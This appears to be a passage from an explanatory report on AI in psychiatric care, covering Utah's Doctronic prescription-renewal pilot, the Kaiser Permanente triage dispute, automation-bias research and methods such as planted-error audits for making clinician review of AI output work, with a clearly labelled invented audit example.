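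Patients who already have a prescription could benefit more directly. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and relapse, so getting a renewal at midnight may be safer than waiting a week without pills. State officials cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost, so faster renewals could address only part of the problem. The estimate covers all medicines, not just psychiatric drugs. The state also did not yet have robust evidence that Doctronic's patients were better off.

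Easier renewals may also keep people on drugs they no longer need. In Futurism's *AI Psychiatrist*, Kious warns that automation could contribute to an "epidemic of over-treatment". Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises a related concern, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a checkup. Legion's required visits should limit both problems. But a clinician who sees that Maria is stable and reports no side effects will probably agree with the AI's renewal even if she could have stopped the drug six months ago, so concordance doesn't measure this kind of mistake.

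### The medical board's request to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended on April 20 that the state immediately suspend Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

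The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They added that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, which they considered against the purpose of Utah's open meetings law.

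The officials' main reason for continuing the pilot was that a physician approved every renewal, so it was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This was a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but it doesn't answer the board's deeper objection, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can remove that physician.

The state invited the board to help evaluate the pilot by looking at concordance rates and escalations. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, told the board that concordance alone couldn't establish safety and warned that automation bias could affect the reviewing physicians. It urged the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until there was independent evidence on whether the AI missed important problems or wrongly approved or denied renewals.

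The dispute changed how Utah supervises these pilots. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office to discuss new proposals. The state removed the heart drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews in the acne pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

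### Accountability and expansion

Michelle Mello, the Stanford legal scholar, thinks it is unclear who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she said courts hadn't decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to rule on it.

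Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, state officials proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. The state's FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

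Every renewal still carries a physician's name. Under Doctronic's original agreement, the state would not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient, but patients kept their right to sue. Once physicians review only a sample, most renewals will carry the name of a physician who never reviewed them, which puts that physician close to the "liability sponge" described earlier.

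Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI tool after adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start. Doctronic plans to update its AI regularly and hopes to add more drugs. If it changes the AI after the first 250 cases, the concordance rate from those cases will be for a version that patients no longer use.

Utah has also expanded its use of AI. In June, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked whether renewals would lead to AI ordering diagnostic tests. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced on October 5. One AI renews prescriptions and screens patients for suicidal thoughts, another prescribes acne treatments, and a third assigns diagnoses and drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. None starts psychiatric drugs,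 and each went through its own approval process. Still, the state approved them before it had published any results from Doctronic operating without advance review.

Utah also announced a network of outside evaluators that day (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The evaluators will examine new proposals before approval. Independent auditors and academic health organizations will also test the AI's safeguards and review anonymized records of its decisions. This partly answers a criticism Mello made in March, when the state had no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings.

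Outside auditors have less reason than a company's own physicians to approve the AI's work, but they will miss the same problems if they see only its decision records. An auditor reading Maria's answers would learn that she slept well and liked her medication. Someone would have to follow up with her or check her later health records to discover that she became manic three weeks later.

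## What would make a clinician's check work better?

Employers usually decide how many cases a clinician reviews in a day, which limits the time for each review. Training and better software won't help much if clinicians have no time to use them. At one of the largest US health systems, staff have gone on strike over who should screen patients and what part AI should play.

### The Kaiser Permanente dispute

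About 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider and insurer, held a one-day strike in Northern California on March 18, 2026. Associated Press' *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* (2026) reports that they feared the company would replace therapists with AI. Kaiser denied that it would.

The strikers were also protesting changes to triage. Licensed clinicians used to screen new patients by phone for 10 to 15 minutes, according to NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*. Strikers said that now unlicensed operators read from a script or patients fill in an online "e-visit" instead. They said the triage team at the Walnut Creek clinic had shrunk from nine clinicians to three.

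Two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that AI does not replace human assessment or make care decisions, and that the company had 25 percent more licensed mental health clinicians in the region than five years earlier. Both accounts could be right, since a company can hire more therapists while assigning fewer of them to triage.

The staffing changes don't show that AI had taken over triage. Kaiser told NPR that it was evaluating software from Limbic, the company behind the phone therapy service described earlier, but was not using it. Therapists quoted in KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) say they already see AI in triage. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports that Kaiser says the e-visit doesn't use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions,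 but that it gave no details of the technology.

A fixed questionnaire can leave clinicians out of the loop just as AI can. In a July complaint to regulators, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) lists the e-visit's 15 multiple-choice questions. Eight come from a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. The e-visit leaves out the ninth, which is about thoughts of death or self-harm, although its opening page tells people with such thoughts to phone their clinic. None of the 15 questions covers past mania, so Maria's answers would look like ordinary depression.

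The union says the e-visit recommends care within seconds, before any clinician could have read the answers. Kaiser had written in December 2025 that a health professional reviews the answers and replies within four hours. California's health plan regulator is investigating. Kaiser says every screen shows a number patients can call to reach a person, and that it trains clerical staff to pass emergencies to clinicians, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*.

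A Kaiser therapist told CalMatters that her patients now arrive with more severe symptoms because the new system wrongly classified them as able to wait. This is one clinician's account, given during a labor dispute. A fair test would compare how often the old and new systems sent patients to the wrong level of care.

The union wants a contract that limits AI to supporting therapists, as the Southern California contract does, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*. In June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said the union had rejected its offer of a joint committee to advise on AI. They still had no contract in early September. Neither proposal, as described, would guarantee clinicians a minimum amount of time to check AI output.

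### What time pressure does to a review

Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychiatrist and union steward, told the Associated Press that managers also wanted to cut the time clinicians spend on notes and patient messages. Clinicians would need some of that time to correct AI drafts. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes a Walnut Creek triage clinician who takes almost two dozen calls a day. At 15 minutes each, those calls would fill nearly six hours.

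Some of the best evidence on hurried review comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then took a two-week break and repeated the task with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half the images.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had answered correctly without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

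Researchers can measure how far advice pulls a person's judgment with the formula

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the final one. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose a psychiatrist would have put a patient's suicide risk at 10 percent, sees an AI estimate of 2 percent and settles on 6 percent. The weight is 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

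The experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of their changes may have been ordinary variation between attempts. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on automation when time was short. Psychiatric clinics would have to test the effect of time pressure on their own reviewers. Longer reviews would add a lot of work, since giving a clinician three minutes instead of 90 seconds for each of 40 drafts takes another hour a day.

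### Losing the skill, or never gaining it

Even a clinician with plenty of time can't catch errors they no longer know how to recognize. Clinicians can lose that skill by leaving the task to a machine, which is called deskilling. The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez reports that after AI became routine, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. The study only compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

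No one seems to have measured this loss of skill in psychiatry. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that psychologists could lose diagnostic skill in the same way, but relies on the colonoscopy study. Researchers could have clinicians interview patients without AI before a clinic adopts it and again a year later, then compare both sets of diagnoses with an expert panel's. A small decline would be hard to detect because psychiatrists disagree about diagnoses.

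Trainees, by contrast, may never learn to do the task alone. According to the union's complaint, new triage clinicians at Kaiser used to spend four weeks watching an experienced colleague, then take calls under observation, and they generally needed about a year to become fully competent. If software handles the routine calls, trainees lose much of that practice.

Clinicians may also learn the software's mistakes. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images of invented tissue samples with or without help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. People with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 out of ten such samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

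The participants weren't clinicians, and a good supervisor might correct such habits. But a trainee who learns from software that often misses bipolar disorder could approve the same mistake after qualifying as a psychiatrist. Clinics could reduce this risk by having trainees assess some patients without AI and discuss those cases with a supervisor, though this takes time from both the trainee and the supervisor.

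### Recording a judgment first

Clinicians could record their own conclusion before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't shape their first impression. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 150 laypeople in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

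| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer given with the AI's assessment on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Participants who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's assessment. Many then changed a correct answer, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright, but 67 compromised by choosing "medium". In psychiatric triage, a compromise like that could mean that someone who needs help today gets an appointment next week.

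Asking clinicians for their own judgment before they see the AI's answer may therefore do little if they can revise it afterward. A clinic could send serious disagreements between the clinician and the AI to a second clinician who sees neither answer. This would take more staff time. Clinicians might also perform differently from laypeople. For draft notes, writing a full version first would defeat the purpose of the scribe, but a psychiatrist could jot down a few facts, such as suicidal thoughts, medication changes and any past mania, before opening the draft.

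### Showing how uncertain the AI is

A reviewer who knows that the AI is unsure about a case can examine that case more closely. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68 percent. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. Knowing the accuracy rate may have made them cautious, but they had made their own predictions first, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

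The same article describes Catalan prison officials who disagree with a risk-scoring system only 3.2 percent of the time. Of the inmates it classifies as high risk, only 18 percent reoffend, a figure the system doesn't show the officials. The officials are right to agree in some cases, such as when the system correctly rates an inmate as low risk. But officials who don't know how often a "high risk" label is wrong can't judge how much weight to give it.

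To identify doubtful answers, reviewers need a reliable estimate of the AI's confidence in each case, not just its overall accuracy rate. If answers given 95 percent confidence are right only 70 percent of the time, the estimates will steer reviewers away from cases they should check. Clinics would need to keep comparing the AI's confidence estimates with its results, especially after an update.

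### Training reviewers in the AI's errors

General training in AI may not be enough, since the physicians in the trial described earlier had it and still followed the AI's bad advice. Training on a particular tool could be more useful if its mistakes form a pattern. A psychiatrist could review 20 cases in which the software missed bipolar disorder, learn what information it overlooked and practice asking for it.

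The clinic should then test reviewers on new cases, including some in which the AI is right. Otherwise, the training might produce reviewers who distrust everything, catching more errors but also overturning more correct answers. The training will also become outdated if a new version of the software fails in different ways.

### Spending more time on risky cases

A clinic can spend more of its review time on cases where an error would do the most harm. With an hour for 40 drafts, a psychiatrist could spend 30 seconds on each of 30 routine ones and four and a half minutes on each of the other ten. Those ten might include drafts that involve a new medicine, a recent discharge from hospital or any mention of self-harm.

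This works only if the clinic can tell which cases are risky. Maria's file would look routine because it doesn't mention her ten days of elation. Clinics should therefore also fully review a random sample of unflagged cases, as Grow Therapy does with its coach's conversations. Automated flags may also save little time, since nearly all the counseling summaries described earlier triggered at least one.

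### Planting known errors

A clinic can learn what reviewers miss by mixing test cases with known AI errors into their ordinary work. This directly measures *d* in the earlier formula, the share of errors they catch. Adding test cases with correct AI answers measures *w*, the share of correct answers they change to wrong ones.

The test cases should be fictional or based on old, anonymized records, and the software must keep them out of real patients' files. Managers should tell clinicians about the tests in advance and use the results to improve the review rather than to punish individuals. The clinic also has to pay for the time reviewers spend on test cases, which don't directly help any patient.

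Testing reviewers with planted errors can overstate how many real errors they catch if the planted ones are easier to spot or the reviewers are looking out for them. The estimate is also uncertain when few errors are planted. If reviewers catch 24 of 40, their true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 74 percent.

### Logging overrides and outcomes

A useful log would record the AI's recommendation, the clinician's decision, the reason for any change and what happened to the patient. If clinicians keep changing the same kind of recommendation, the AI may be faulty, or the clinicians may be rejecting useful advice.

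A low override rate doesn't show that the AI is accurate, so the clinic also needs to follow up on approved cases. Patient outcomes help, though they don't settle every disagreement.

If clinicians have to log a reason only when they override the AI, approval becomes the easier choice. Asking for a short reason for every decision would prevent this, but at 20 seconds each, the reasons would add about 13 minutes to a day with 40 reviews.

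### When AI checks the clinician

Robert Levenson has suggested that clinicians might need an AI in the loop, which reverses the usual arrangement. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, propose a system that analyzes recordings of therapy sessions and tells a human supervisor which to review first. They say that supervisors often review trainees' cases at weekly meetings, so an urgent case may wait 72 hours.

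Their system uses an LLM to analyze the words, along with measurements of the patient's voice and facial movements. It then calculates an urgency score:

(0.40*R* + 0.35*S* + 0.25(1 − *E*)) × (1 + *V*)

*R* is the patient's risk, *S* is the severity of symptoms and *E* is the therapist's experience, each from 0 to 1. *V* raises the score when the patient's emotions change sharply or their face seems to contradict their words. A score above 0.7 alerts the supervisor immediately, and a score between 0.4 and 0.7 gives the session priority. Suicidal thoughts or disclosures of abuse trigger an alert regardless of the score.

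The formula lowers the score for more experienced therapists. If risk and severity are both 0.9 and *V* is 0, the score is 0.875 for a therapist whose experience is rated 0.2 and 0.675 for one with the maximum rating. The supervisor gets an immediate alert only about the less experienced therapist. Yet experienced therapists can also make mistakes, and they often have no supervisor checking their sessions.

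Sharma and colleagues argue that reading facial expressions could catch patients who deny distress while looking distressed. But in their own example of such a patient, the score rises only to 0.395, just below the threshold for priority review.

The evidence for the system is thin. The researchers tested it on 22 interviews in which a virtual interviewer, rather than a therapist, screened people for depression. It identified two interviewing techniques with 95.5 percent accuracy, but was right about risk in only 63.6 percent of the interviews. With so few interviews, the risk result can't be distinguished from chance. Five licensed supervisors rated the system's urgency decisions 3.9 out of 5 on average, but the researchers didn't test whether it helped supervisors catch therapists' mistakes or made patients safer.

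Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that AI can't supervise therapists and present the system as a way to sort sessions. They also want clinics to track override rates from the first day, because supervisors might simply accept the system's decisions. Patients may speak less freely if they know that software is analyzing their faces. Illinois's ban on using AI to detect emotions or mental states would probably rule the system out there. Elsewhere, a trial could give some supervisors the alerts and others their usual schedule, then compare how many dangerous sessions each group found and how quickly it acted.

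### A three-month audit

The figures below describe an invented clinic where AI summarizes each new referral and proposes how soon someone should see the patient. Clinicians read the summary and record how urgent they think the case is, then see the AI's proposal and make a final decision. In three months, they handle 1,200 real referrals and 150 test cases, 50 of which contain a wrong proposal.

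| What the clinic collects | Invented result |
|---|---|
| AI proposals changed in real cases | 71 of 1,200 (6%) |
| Planted errors corrected | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Correct test proposals spoiled | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Planted errors accepted after a correct first judgment | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Wrong AI proposals in a random sample of real cases | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Median time per review | 70 seconds |

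To find out how often the AI is wrong, a senior clinician who hasn't seen its proposals phones 150 randomly chosen patients soon after referral. If a patient needs urgent help, the clinic acts at once. At 15 minutes each, the calls take about 38 hours, or three hours a week for about 13 weeks.

An error rate of 8 percent means about 96 of the 1,200 proposals are wrong. If reviewers catch 40 percent of those, they correct about 38. But they also make 3 percent of the 1,104 correct proposals wrong, which adds about 33 errors. Three months of review therefore reduces the clinic's errors from 96 to about 91.

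Even that may be too optimistic, because all the planted errors were visible in the summaries. If reviewers can find half of the AI's real errors only by talking to the patient, they correct about 19 of the 96 and still add 33 new ones, leaving 110 errors. The clinic should also keep a separate count of dangerous errors, such as a missed suicide plan.

Reviewers' true catch rate for planted errors could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent, so even at the high end they would miss nearly half. They could also be spoiling anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent of correct proposals, which would add between 11 and 88 errors. The clinic would need more test cases with correct proposals to know whether its review does more good than harm.

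For 15 of the 30 planted errors that clinicians missed, their first answer was right but they changed it after seeing the AI's, so a second opinion when the clinician and the AI disagree might help. For the other 15, their first answer was already wrong, so they may need better training or more information about the patient.

To test whether time is the problem, the clinic could double the time for each review in alternate weeks and divide the planted errors equally between the two schedules. If clinicians caught 14 of 25 errors with the extra time and 6 of 25 in the usual time, the clinic would have good reason to make the longer reviews permanent. Before the audit, it should decide how many errors reviewers must catch and what it will do if they fall short. If managers set the standard after seeing the results, they may accept a catch rate of 40 percent.
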